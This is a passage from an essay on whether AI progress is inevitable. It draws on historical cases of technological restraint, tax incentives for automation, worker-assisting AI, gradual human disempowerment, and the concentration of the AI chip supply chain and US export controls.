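Competition soon strained the rules even in universities. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the researcher's colleagues discovered the breach in February and continued to study the resulting bacteria before eventually destroying them. Outside the laboratories, people argued over the research in town meetings, state legislatures and Congress. Fredrickson (1991) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that half a decade passed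 before scientists and the public had largely reconciled.

Berg and Singer report that scientists went on to do millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. The NIH relaxed its rules as the evidence came in, and by 1995 most such experiments were unregulated. Scientists paused certain experiments for a few months and later accepted some loss of speed and convenience, but they never gave up the technology. The case is good evidence that a small field with one main funder can stop briefly and then proceed carefully. Nobody tried to stop genetic engineering for good, so the case is poor evidence that anyone could have done so.

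### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

The organizers of Asilomar kept the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. It became a practical question in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult's cell. Within weeks, President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. Dozens of countries have since outlawed reproductive cloning, the creation of a child who is a genetic copy of someone else. The United States has no federal law against it, although several states ban it. In 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning on a split vote.

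No one is known to have cloned a person in the 29 years since then. Law is only part of the reason. Dolly was the one success from 277 attempts, and when Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they implanted embryos in 63 surrogate mothers and got two surviving infants. A doctor who tried this with people would cause many miscarriages and probably produce some very sick children. Most people who want children can have them in other ways, so for them the only benefit of cloning would be a child with one particular set of genes.

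Heritable gene editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to later generations. It became much easier after 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. *Trust in Science* points out that the debate began much as it had in the 1970s, with informal talks among scientists, a published call for a ban on some uses, then a conference. Many European countries had already banned heritable editing in the 1990s. Since 2015, Congress has barred American drug regulators from considering any trial of it.

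In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born the next year. Chinese guidelines prohibited such births but set no criminal penalty, so the authorities prosecuted him for practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China then made implanting an edited embryo a crime.

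In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) calls the genetic modification of people a notable case of restraint, because many countries have held back without any explicit agreement, although she thinks it would make them more competitive. China's imprisonment of He Jiankui supports her, since his experiment had put the country ahead of its rivals. But the public learned of the experiment partly because he wanted credit for it. A doctor who kept quiet would have been much harder to catch, so nobody can be sure that only three gene-edited babies have been born.

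Heritable gene editing has also offered little benefit so far, because couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can usually have several embryos tested and implant a healthy one. Editing would offer much more if it could safely raise intelligence or prevent common diseases, but those depend on hundreds or thousands of genes. The ban has not yet been tested by wide demand from parents. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to research heritable editing, which suggests that some investors expect its value to rise.

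### Supersonic airliners

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had jets fly over Oklahoma City for six months, causing up to eight booms a day, and about a quarter of the residents it surveyed said they could never learn to live with the booms. The government was then paying most of the cost of developing an American supersonic airliner. In March 1971, after the government had spent close to $1 billion, the Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop the funding. Opponents objected to the cost and the noise, and some feared that the exhaust would damage the ozone layer. Boeing, which had the contract, did not continue with its own money.

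In 1973, the FAA prohibited civil flights faster than sound over the United States to protect people from sonic booms, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights*. The ban allowed test flights with special permission. It was easy to enforce because people on the ground would have heard the boom from any airliner that broke it.

Britain and France went ahead with their supersonic airliner, Concorde. It crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours and carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a lot of fuel and only two airlines bought it. The Soviet Union's version carried passengers for less than a year. Boeing, meanwhile, sold more than 1,500 of its slower 747s. The countries that built supersonic airliners lost money on them, so the United States faced little pressure to revive the program it had given up.

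The United States is now moving to lift its ban on supersonic flight over land. In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* gives the deadline as 3 December 2025, but the agency did not publish its proposal until 2 July 2026. The FAA (2026) proposes allowing supersonic flights that meet an interim noise standard. One way to meet it is to fly at the right height and only slightly above the speed of sound. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, so the shock wave bends back upwards before it reaches anyone. The public comment period closed on 17 August, and DLA Piper (2026) described the rule as still pending a week later.

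The US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land has lasted 53 years. The FAA now calls it outdated because pilots can keep sonic booms from reaching the ground, but the president ordered the repeal before the agency had settled on a noise standard. A ban that one government imposes alone can end when that government's priorities change, even if the original danger remains.

### Chlorofluorocarbons and the Montreal Protocol

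Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, did not burn and were barely poisonous, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronic parts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring.

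Two years later 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon tightened it to a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Every country has since joined. Members agreed not to trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join meant losing customers and suppliers. From 1990 rich countries also paid poorer ones to switch.

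The protocol survived at least one serious breach. In 2018 scientists found that the air contained more of one CFC than the reported phase-out could explain. Measurements in South Korea and Japan helped others trace much of it to eastern China, where factories were apparently using it illegally to make foam. Emissions fell sharply after the Chinese authorities acted. Scientists could discover the breach without inspecting factories because the gas drifted across the border.

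Self-interest favoured restraint unusually strongly. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the Montreal Protocol's original cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals would cost the country about $21 billion and prevent nearly $1.4 trillion of damage there, even if no other country took part. Most of that benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century, so the figure depends heavily on how one values a life. But even if the benefit was only a tenth as large, the United States would have gained by acting alone, which a country in a prisoner's dilemma never does.

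Before the Montreal Protocol, firms had substitutes for CFCs in spray cans but not in most refrigerators, car air conditioners or circuit boards, so the protocol was not as easy as some people suggest. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when further government action looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as a treaty became likely. The prospect of a law created a market for substitutes. Chemists were also lucky that good substitutes were possible.

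### How researchers have collected cases

A few impressive examples are easy to find, so some researchers have tried to search more widely. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, listed technologies that she thought worries about safety or ethics had slowed drastically. Her list included genetics, nuclear energy, fracking and much medical research. American regulators, for example, prohibited human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also noted that minor obstacles can delay even technologies that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. She concluded that economic forces are weaker than people think.

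AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. A case counts only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and gave it up because of harm that would not fall directly on them. Researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching published work, then choose promising ones to study. By late 2023, according to AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, they had investigated three:

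- Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments.
- Nuclear power plants that some countries did not build would have saved them $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, might have saved 100,000 to a million lives in the Covid-19 pandemic by speeding up approval.

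CFCs and human genetic engineering appear only on the project's list of plausible cases that nobody there had investigated.

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, concludes that social norms can strongly discourage a technology, especially when regulations back them up. Scientists have particular influence early on, though their taboos can collapse quickly. After the prestigious climate scientist Paul Crutzen published on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. Korzekwa also found that limits on use slow development, because engineers learn to make things cheaper by building more of them. Society gave up a great deal by holding technologies back, but his main doubt is whether anyone with the power to decide was strongly tempted to do otherwise. For example, approving a vaccine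 two months sooner saves many lives but may earn its maker little extra.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, looks more broadly in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) at technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, for any reason. He has put his longlist at about 160 candidates, many of which still need proper study. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped radiological "death dust" weapons. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb with 670,000 times the force of the one used on Hiroshima, but no one built it. England went without mechanized sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

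That last example shows that the list is too broad, since people who misread the law did not decide to hold anything back. Maas accepts that the motives are often hard to establish. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who thought petrol engines more manly, but batteries were also heavy and ran down quickly. He argues more convincingly that historians overlook weapons nobody built, which makes restraint look rarer than it was. His list shows that many feasible projects ended for political reasons, but not how often restraint succeeds, because he did not count the attempts that failed.

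Kevin Kelly looked at much the same history in The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition* (2006) and came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that bans merely postpone a technology. He searched the past thousand years for official bans by a nation, religion or culture, and found only about 40. Most did not last long, and recent ones were shorter than old ones. But Kelly plotted only bans that had already ended. A ban that began in 1996 could appear on his chart only if it had lasted ten years or less, so recent bans were bound to look short. His chart excluded the ban on supersonic flight and the limits on CFCs because both were still in force when he wrote.

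The lists also differ on individual cases. Kelly says Japan's shoguns outlawed guns for a century, while Maas describes a ban of 250 years. Many historians think the shoguns restricted guns without banning them. Whichever account is right, Japan was at peace under a single government and had little contact with foreign armies, so its example is weak evidence about whether rival powers can hold back a technology.

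Jeffrey Heninger, who carried out the AI Impacts case studies, argues in its *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that most of the known global pauses have lasted about 50 years. None of them needed a world government or a police state. In 1973 American officials expected nuclear power to supply more than half the country's electricity by 2000, but regulation made new plants so expensive that it has supplied about a fifth. Heninger thinks preventing an invention is much easier than stopping its spread, because most industries innovate in only a few cities and the people there do not simply move abroad when a government restricts them. Some of the pauses are still in force, so 50 years is a minimum for those, but he also chose cases in which a pause had worked.

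### Whether restraint works only when little is at stake

Barnett and colleagues argue that people held back nuclear power because it had cheap substitutes, and human cloning because its benefits would be slow to arrive. One can raise the same objection to the other cases on these lists.

| Technology | What people gave up | Substitutes at the time | Ease of detecting a breach | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
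| Recombinant DNA | A few months of some experiments | None | Low | About 7 months, then rules that the NIH relaxed |
| Reproductive cloning | Little, for most people | Ordinary birth, fertility treatment | Low before birth | 29 years so far |
| Heritable gene editing | Little so far, perhaps much later | Embryo testing, in most cases | Low before birth | About 30 years in much of Europe, with one known breach |
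| Supersonic flight over the US | Faster domestic travel | Ordinary jets | Very high | 53 years, now under review |
| CFCs | A cheap and safe chemical with many uses | Few in 1987, many by the late 1990s | Fairly high | 37 years so far |

Supersonic flight fits the objection best, because passengers could take an ordinary jet and the countries that went ahead gained almost nothing. The ban may have kept the benefit small, since it closed the large American domestic market to Concorde, but fuel costs would have limited sales anyway. Cloning also fits. Heritable editing fits for now, but it will be a better test if it ever offers healthy parents something that embryo testing cannot.

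Recombinant DNA was immensely valuable, had no substitute, and was the technology that scientists held back most briefly. Barnett and colleagues would predict this, but it does not confirm their explanation, because the scientists intended the pause to be temporary and later evidence showed that the danger was small. If the first experiments had made laboratory workers ill, governments might have kept strict rules for much longer.

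CFCs are the hardest case for the objection that governments hold back a technology only when it has a substitute and offers no overwhelming advantage. Industry had no good replacement for many CFCs when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and substitutes became available partly because governments had decided to restrict them. But no country expected CFCs to give it power over its rivals, and most governments thought the damage to the ozone layer would cost them more than the phase-out. The case therefore weakens the claim about substitutes but not the claim about overwhelming advantages.

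The three cases that AI Impacts studied suggest a better version of the objection, which is that restraint is easier when the people who decide would capture little of the benefit. Geoengineering and challenge trials may have been worth trillions of dollars, but the gains would have gone to the public at large and the blame for any accident to a few officials or companies. Who would benefit can be checked before the outcome is known, whereas the size of the benefit is often a guess. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas warns that people tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

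By that measure AI is a hard case, because it earns money as it develops, while many of the abandoned technologies would have earned nothing until they were finished. Korzekwa also expects companies to capture more of the value of AI than they could of geoengineering or nuclear power. He adds that halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the risk, but a single superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If so, rules that slowed AI development in only some countries, as rules on nuclear power slowed plant construction, would fail.

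Grace replies that no economic force would push companies to build a superintelligence likely to destroy everyone, though they might still build one by mistake. For less extreme kinds of AI, the history of CFCs suggests looking for substitutes early. The assistive tools that Drago recommends could substitute for workplace agents if someone makes them good and cheap enough, and a law limiting agents would give companies a reason to try.

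## Taxes, labour rules and the choice between replacing and assisting workers

A company can use AI to replace workers or to help them do more. The choice depends partly on what each option costs, which governments influence through taxes, research funding and labour law. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, thinks these policies also affect what engineers invent. In Prospect's *AI's biggest secret* (2025), he complained that almost everyone in the AI industry considers AGI inevitable and that hardly anyone mentions choice.

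Acemoglu expects AI to transform the world, but he argues that people can change the direction of innovation. Engineers can use the same advances in computing to build machines that do people's jobs or tools that let people do new things. He credits the computer mouse, hyperlinks and the internet to engineers who wanted to extend human abilities. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who wanted machines to match people, wrongly predicted in 1970 that a machine would have the intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. These examples support building assistive tools, although much recent progress in AI has come from companies pursuing AGI.

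### How innovation gets a direction

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) sorts technologies by how they affect the value of workers' skills. Most of its examples come from electricians' work.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' skills |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers faster | Electric cable stripper | Uncertain |
| Makes existing machines better | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Uncertain |
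| Automates a task | Robot that installs cable | Falls |
| Creates new tasks | Fibre optics and computer networks | Rises |
| Lets less expert people do a task | Clip-on blood oxygen meter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |

Automation usually makes an industry more productive, but it also reduces the share of income that goes to workers. In American manufacturing, that share fell from 74 per cent in 1981 to 46 per cent in 2016. New tasks for workers raise their share of income. More than six in ten Americans at work in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940, which helps explain why two centuries of automation have not driven that share towards zero.

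A firm automates a task when a machine can do it for less than a worker, after tax. Developers build what they expect firms to buy. A tax cut on machines therefore leads firms to automate more now and draws research towards automation and away from tools that would create work.

Firms may also automate when it barely raises productivity. Workers with scarce knowledge can bargain for higher pay, and a machine that makes them replaceable weakens their position. Managers may accept a slightly less productive method if it gives shareholders a larger share of the proceeds. Researchers' aims also influence whether AI replaces or assists workers. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues object in *How AI Fails Us* (2021) that developers measure progress by how well machines replicate people rather than by how much they help people.

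The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone knows what "pro-worker AI" means. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, he says he wants technology to raise welfare and reduce inequality but can't tell from the 2026 paper which AI would qualify. He has a point, because Acemoglu and colleagues only tentatively classify a search tool for American patent examiners as pro-worker. The tool helps examiners' careers if they spend the time it saves on deeper comparisons, but if they do the same work faster, it may only save labour. A government that wanted to subsidize pro-worker AI would have trouble defining it, because the same software can have either effect.

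### How the tax gap can tip a decision

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that taxes, mostly payroll and income tax, take 25.5 per cent of what an American firm spends on labour. The figure rises to 33.5 per cent if it includes the public benefits that people lose when they find work. The tax on the return from equipment and software was much lower and had been falling, from about 20 per cent in 2000 to 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the fall to 10 per cent came from rules that let firms deduct the price of a machine sooner.

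MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) still gives 25.5 and 5 per cent as the current rates. In 2025 the government permanently restored the rule that lets firms deduct the full price of equipment and software in the first year.

An example with invented figures shows how this gap can change a decision. A machine costs $400,000, loses $40,000 of its value each year, and must earn its investors $24,000 a year after tax. It does the work of one person, who takes home $50,000. The tax on capital falls only on the investors' return, so

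Yearly cost of the machine = 40,000 + 24,000 / (1 − tax rate on capital)

Yearly cost of the worker = 50,000 / (1 − tax rate on labour)

With labour taxed at 25.5 per cent, the worker costs the firm about $67,100.

| Tax rate on capital | Machine | Worker | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.5% (same as labour) | $72,200 | $67,100 | Worker |
| 20% (2000) | $70,000 | $67,100 | Worker |
| 10% (2010s) | $66,700 | $67,100 | Machine |
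| 5% (after 2017) | $65,300 | $67,100 | Machine |

The firm would have kept the worker at the tax rates of 2000, but at today's rates it would replace the worker with the same machine, even though the machine would cost $14,000 a year more than the worker without taxes. Acemoglu calls this "so-so automation", which puts people out of work without making the economy much more productive.

Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that the best tax rates would be about 18 per cent on labour and 27 per cent on capital, which would raise employment by 4 per cent. Their model also implies that the capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost the government about $163,000 for each job created, while spending the same money on labour tax cuts would have created jobs for about $46,000 each. If past policy has already pushed research too far towards automation, correcting the taxes might not be enough,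 and the government may also need to subsidize other kinds of innovation for a time.

The economists Eric Zwick and Lawrence Katz published criticisms alongside the tax paper. Zwick pointed out that faster deductions change when a firm pays tax but not the total it deducts, so they are worth little when interest rates are low. He also noted that firms that bought more equipment because of these deductions did not generally cut jobs, and some studies found that employment rose. Katz added that capital can move abroad when a government taxes it. In France, automation increased employment in industries that faced foreign competition, presumably because it helped them keep customers.

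Katz and Zwick also doubted that a special tax on so-so automation could work, because tax officials would have to judge whether each purchase replaced workers, and accountants would relabel purchases to avoid the tax. Despite these objections, there is little doubt that the United States taxes labour more heavily than machines, but the objections make the estimated effects on employment much less certain.

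Taxes also matter less as AI gets cheaper. If the machine in the example were half the price, it would cost $36,100 a year even with capital taxed at 25.5 per cent. The firm would then replace the worker even if the government abolished all taxes on labour. A much heavier tax on machines could still protect the job, but firms in countries without such a tax could undercut the firm that paid it.

### The tomato harvester

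Governments can also steer a technology by paying for the research. The political theorist Langdon Winner gave a well-known example in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). From the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cut tomato plants from the ground and shook the fruit loose. It handled tomatoes roughly, so university researchers bred sturdier varieties, which Winner said had less taste. A private company would have had less reason to develop the machine or the sturdier tomatoes alone, because the machine needed those tomatoes and growers had little use for them without it.

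The harvester saved roughly $5 to $7 a ton compared with picking by hand. It cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large growers. Winner reported that the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although the state produced more tomatoes than before. By the late 1970s, mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

Winner thought the university had worked with large growers for so long that its research served them without anyone plotting against farmworkers. Lawyers for farmworkers sued the university for spending public money in ways that benefited a few private businesses. The university replied that their reasoning would require it to give up all research with any practical use. The farmworkers' side won a partial victory in 1987 but lost it on appeal two years later.

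The agricultural economists Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler estimated in 1970 that the harvester's benefits were large enough to compensate the displaced workers and still leave a large gain. The harm to workers therefore came partly from a decision about who should receive the gains. The harvester might have existed even without California's public money, since engineers at Michigan State University were building one too. That money probably had more effect on when growers got a harvester and which growers could use it than on whether one would exist.

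Restricting the supply of foreign workers sped up the adoption of tomato-harvesting machines in California. Until the end of 1964, the Bracero programme let American growers hire Mexican workers on temporary contracts. The government ended it partly to raise the wages of American farmworkers, and within a few years machines were harvesting nearly all of California's tomatoes for canning. Clemens, Lewis and Postel found in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018) that ending the programme had no measurable effect on farm wages, because growers bought machines or changed crops. A rule that makes labour scarcer can fail to raise wages when employers have a substitute ready, as they now do with AI for some office work.

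### Bargaining and public purchasing

Workers who are still hard to replace can sometimes negotiate limits on how employers use AI. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but in 2023 they struck for nearly five months, partly over AI that might write the scripts. Under the contract they won, studios cannot credit AI as a writer or require writers to use it. The studios agreed because they still needed writers. Customer service workers whose employer already has a working chatbot would have much less bargaining power.

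Governments also influence technology as customers. Acemoglu and colleagues propose starting with health care and education, because public insurance pays for 43 per cent of American health spending and governments pay for 92 per cent of spending on schools. After Congress offered hospitals money in 2009 to adopt electronic records and penalized those that did not, the share of hospitals using them rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all in less than a decade. A public health insurer could similarly pay nurses to do more difficult work with the help of AI. But a government short of money might buy the AI and employ fewer nurses, so public purchasing allows officials to favour AI that helps workers but does not ensure that they will.

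### Whether assistance is only a passing stage

All these policies assume that AI can remain an assistant, but Barnett and colleagues think full automation must eventually replace tools that assist workers. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that an automatic system has to work almost perfectly, while an assistant can be useful even if it makes mistakes. A stethoscope, for example, improves a doctor's diagnoses without making any itself. They therefore expect AI to work better with people than in place of them in many skilled jobs.

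Their argument depends on how reliable AI is, which can change. Chess shows how AI that assists people can later replace them. For some years after a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a person and a computer playing together could beat the best computers. Today's chess programs are so strong that human help adds almost nothing. In other fields, too, researchers have found that some teams of people and AI did worse than the AI alone. Unlike teaching and nursing, however, chess has fixed rules and a clear winner.

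The history of new tasks may be a poor guide for a similar reason. When fibre optics created new work, people did it because no machine could learn it. An AI system that learned as quickly as a person, and cost less, would take the new jobs as well as the old ones. Acemoglu and colleagues are sceptical that such a system is close, and much of their optimism about new tasks depends on that forecast. If they are wrong, their policies may still give people time to retrain, or governments time to decide how people without jobs should live, but they would not keep most people employed.

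### How fast institutions let AI spread

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast AI improves. They reject the determinist view that superintelligence would remove every obstacle, a view they attribute to many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics. They also reject the opposite view that existing professions and rules should stay as they are.

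In medicine, for example, AI may discover promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. A determinist may overlook the trials, while someone who wants to preserve the status quo may see them as a reason to expect little change. Kapoor and colleagues ask how regulators could make testing faster and more efficient. They want to reform institutions so that society benefits from AI sooner, and to make society better able to withstand the harms.

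Narayanan and Kapoor had set out much of this view a year earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" as electricity is normal, which allows for enormous effects. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to rearrange their buildings and their work. Clinical trials could likewise delay a new drug for ten years even if AI ran every laboratory. AI may still spread faster than electricity did, since a firm can start using it over the internet without rebuilding anything. A slow transition gives people time to pass laws, but it doesn't determine whether they end up with jobs.

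By December 2026 AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States, but researchers had found signs of harm to young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied millions of American payroll records from late 2022 to mid-2025. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate tasks, while employment held up where they mainly used it for help. That fits Acemoglu's distinction, although other changes, such as a slump in hiring by technology companies, may explain part of the fall.

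In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They ruled out average effects of AI on pay or hours larger than 1 per cent two years after the release of ChatGPT. AI had also given about 8 per cent of the workers new tasks. Both studies cover a time when AI mostly answered questions and agents could not yet do a day's work on their own, so they are weak evidence about how agents will affect employment.

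### Losing control through many separate decisions

Even a slow transition could end in what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence little by little. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI fills more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people. Laws and elections also give people influence, but Kulveit and colleagues think these would weaken as people lost economic power.

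AI could come to dominate society without anyone choosing that outcome. A company might replace its accountants because its rivals have done so, a ministry might let AI assess benefit claims because that is quicker, and voters might ask AI to explain the news because it is convenient. Each decision may be sensible and has only a tiny effect on who runs society, but together they could leave people dependent on systems they no longer understand well enough to correct.

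The effects could also reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to lobby for laws that favour more automation. If those laws pass, fewer people will have the money or workplace power to oppose the next ones.

The tax gap would make this worse. A government that raises much of its money from wages would lose revenue as AI replaced workers, unless it taxed AI more. Kulveit and colleagues suggest higher taxes on AI revenue, with some of the money supporting human work, and laws that require people to oversee critical decisions. Such taxes would help pay for pensions and schools. But a government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies might listen to them more than to its citizens, so the tax could reduce people's political power even if it also reduced poverty.

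Retired people are some evidence against the theory. Most of them do no paid work, yet in many democracies they vote in large numbers and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. People can evidently keep political power without being economically useful. The evidence is limited, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and so have a reason to protect pensions, and there has never been a democracy in which almost no one works.

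Laws often exist to prevent outcomes that people would not choose as a group, such as a river polluted by many factories that each add a little. A country could use taxes and labour rules in the same way to keep people in important jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures to be costly, and countries that adopted them could fall behind those that did not. A country acting alone could probably keep human judges and teachers, because their work faces little foreign competition. Protecting jobs in export industries or the armed forces would be much harder without an agreement with its rivals.

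## How few companies and chip makers frontier AI depends on

Rivals can enforce an agreement more easily when few companies can break it, and very few can build frontier AI. This is Borretti's main reason for rejecting inevitability. In *On Inevitability* he asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" He writes that a small group of researchers moves back and forth between DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas nobody could prevent superintelligence if a lone genius could run it on a laptop. He thinks the spread of nuclear weapons once looked harder to stop than the race for superintelligence, which involves only the United States and China. Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted the bomb, and even North Korea built one.

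Borretti argues that a few governments could stop frontier AI because they can control the few suppliers it depends on. Something that a few actors could realistically stop is not inevitable. This argument works only if the suppliers remain few for the whole period in question and the governments could realistically decide to act. Borretti adds that the AI companies have little political power to resist regulation, which is doubtful because OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from some of the richest companies in the world.

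### From lithography machines to training runs

Chip factories print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto discs of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that can print with it. Each machine produces the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. A machine costs roughly $200 million, and the newest type costs nearly twice as much.

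TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs, uses these machines to produce nearly all advanced AI chips. Its share of the whole contract chipmaking market, which includes much simpler chips, reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that the company expects its dollar revenue to grow by 44 per cent in 2026 and is increasingly open about its bargaining power. AI chips also need very fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

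The chips that train and run AI models are called accelerators because they do huge numbers of multiplications at once. Analysts measure the world's supply in H100 equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of all AI computing power at more than 60 per cent, with Google and Amazon supplying most of the rest. Total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

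The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. By May the world's stock of AI chips had reached about 20 million H100 equivalents, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth. Companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to expand it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It found that Google owned the most, largely in chips of its own design.

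The last step is the training run, in which many thousands of linked chips work on one model for months. Renting 100,000 H100s for 100 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost $480 million, and developers also pay for staff, failed experiments and the chips that serve customers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as the developers with the most computing power. Frontier developers still used less than half of the world's AI compute in May 2026, so a rule covering only them would miss a great deal of hardware that others could use to train a frontier model.

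### What export controls have shown

The United States has already used this supply chain against China. In October 2022 it banned sales to China of Nvidia's best AI chips and the equipment to make similar ones. The Dutch government, under American pressure, had refused since 2019 to let ASML export its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and ASML has never delivered one there. This has been the most effective control, because the machines are few, enormous and useless without ASML's engineers.

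The controls on finished chips have not kept advanced chips out of China. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market, with links to other chips just slow enough to comply with the rules, and sold it until the American government tightened the rules a year later. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s and released it in December 2024. The company put the rental cost of the final training run at only $5.6 million. Smugglers have brought other chips into China, and in 2024 TSMC learned that chips it had made for another customer were in a processor from Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions.

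China has also built up its own chip industry. In 2023 its largest chipmaker, SMIC, used older lithography machines to make a phone processor that many American officials had thought it could not make. 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, reports that SMIC's revenue rose 20 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, which gave it 5.4 per cent of the contract market, just behind Samsung's 5.9. But that growth came mostly from consumer electronics, memory and the less advanced chips used alongside AI processors, so it is weak evidence that SMIC is catching up with TSMC in AI processors themselves.

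The American government also weakened the controls, trading access to chips for money and diplomatic favours. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then allowed them a few months later in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25 per cent.

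The controls left Chinese developers with less computing power than they wanted. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on chips and had never been money. China still stayed in the race, and the controls gave it a strong reason to make its own chips. They are also an imperfect test of whether governments can restrain AI, because the United States wanted to stay ahead, not to slow AI everywhere. A general limit would have to apply to American companies, over which the US government has much more power because five of them own most of the hardware.

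### Aguirre's limits on computing power

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) compares AI chips to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to make. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He wants governments to prohibit superintelligence by capping the arithmetic operations that go into a model, starting with limits of 10^27 in total and 10^20 a second when the model runs.

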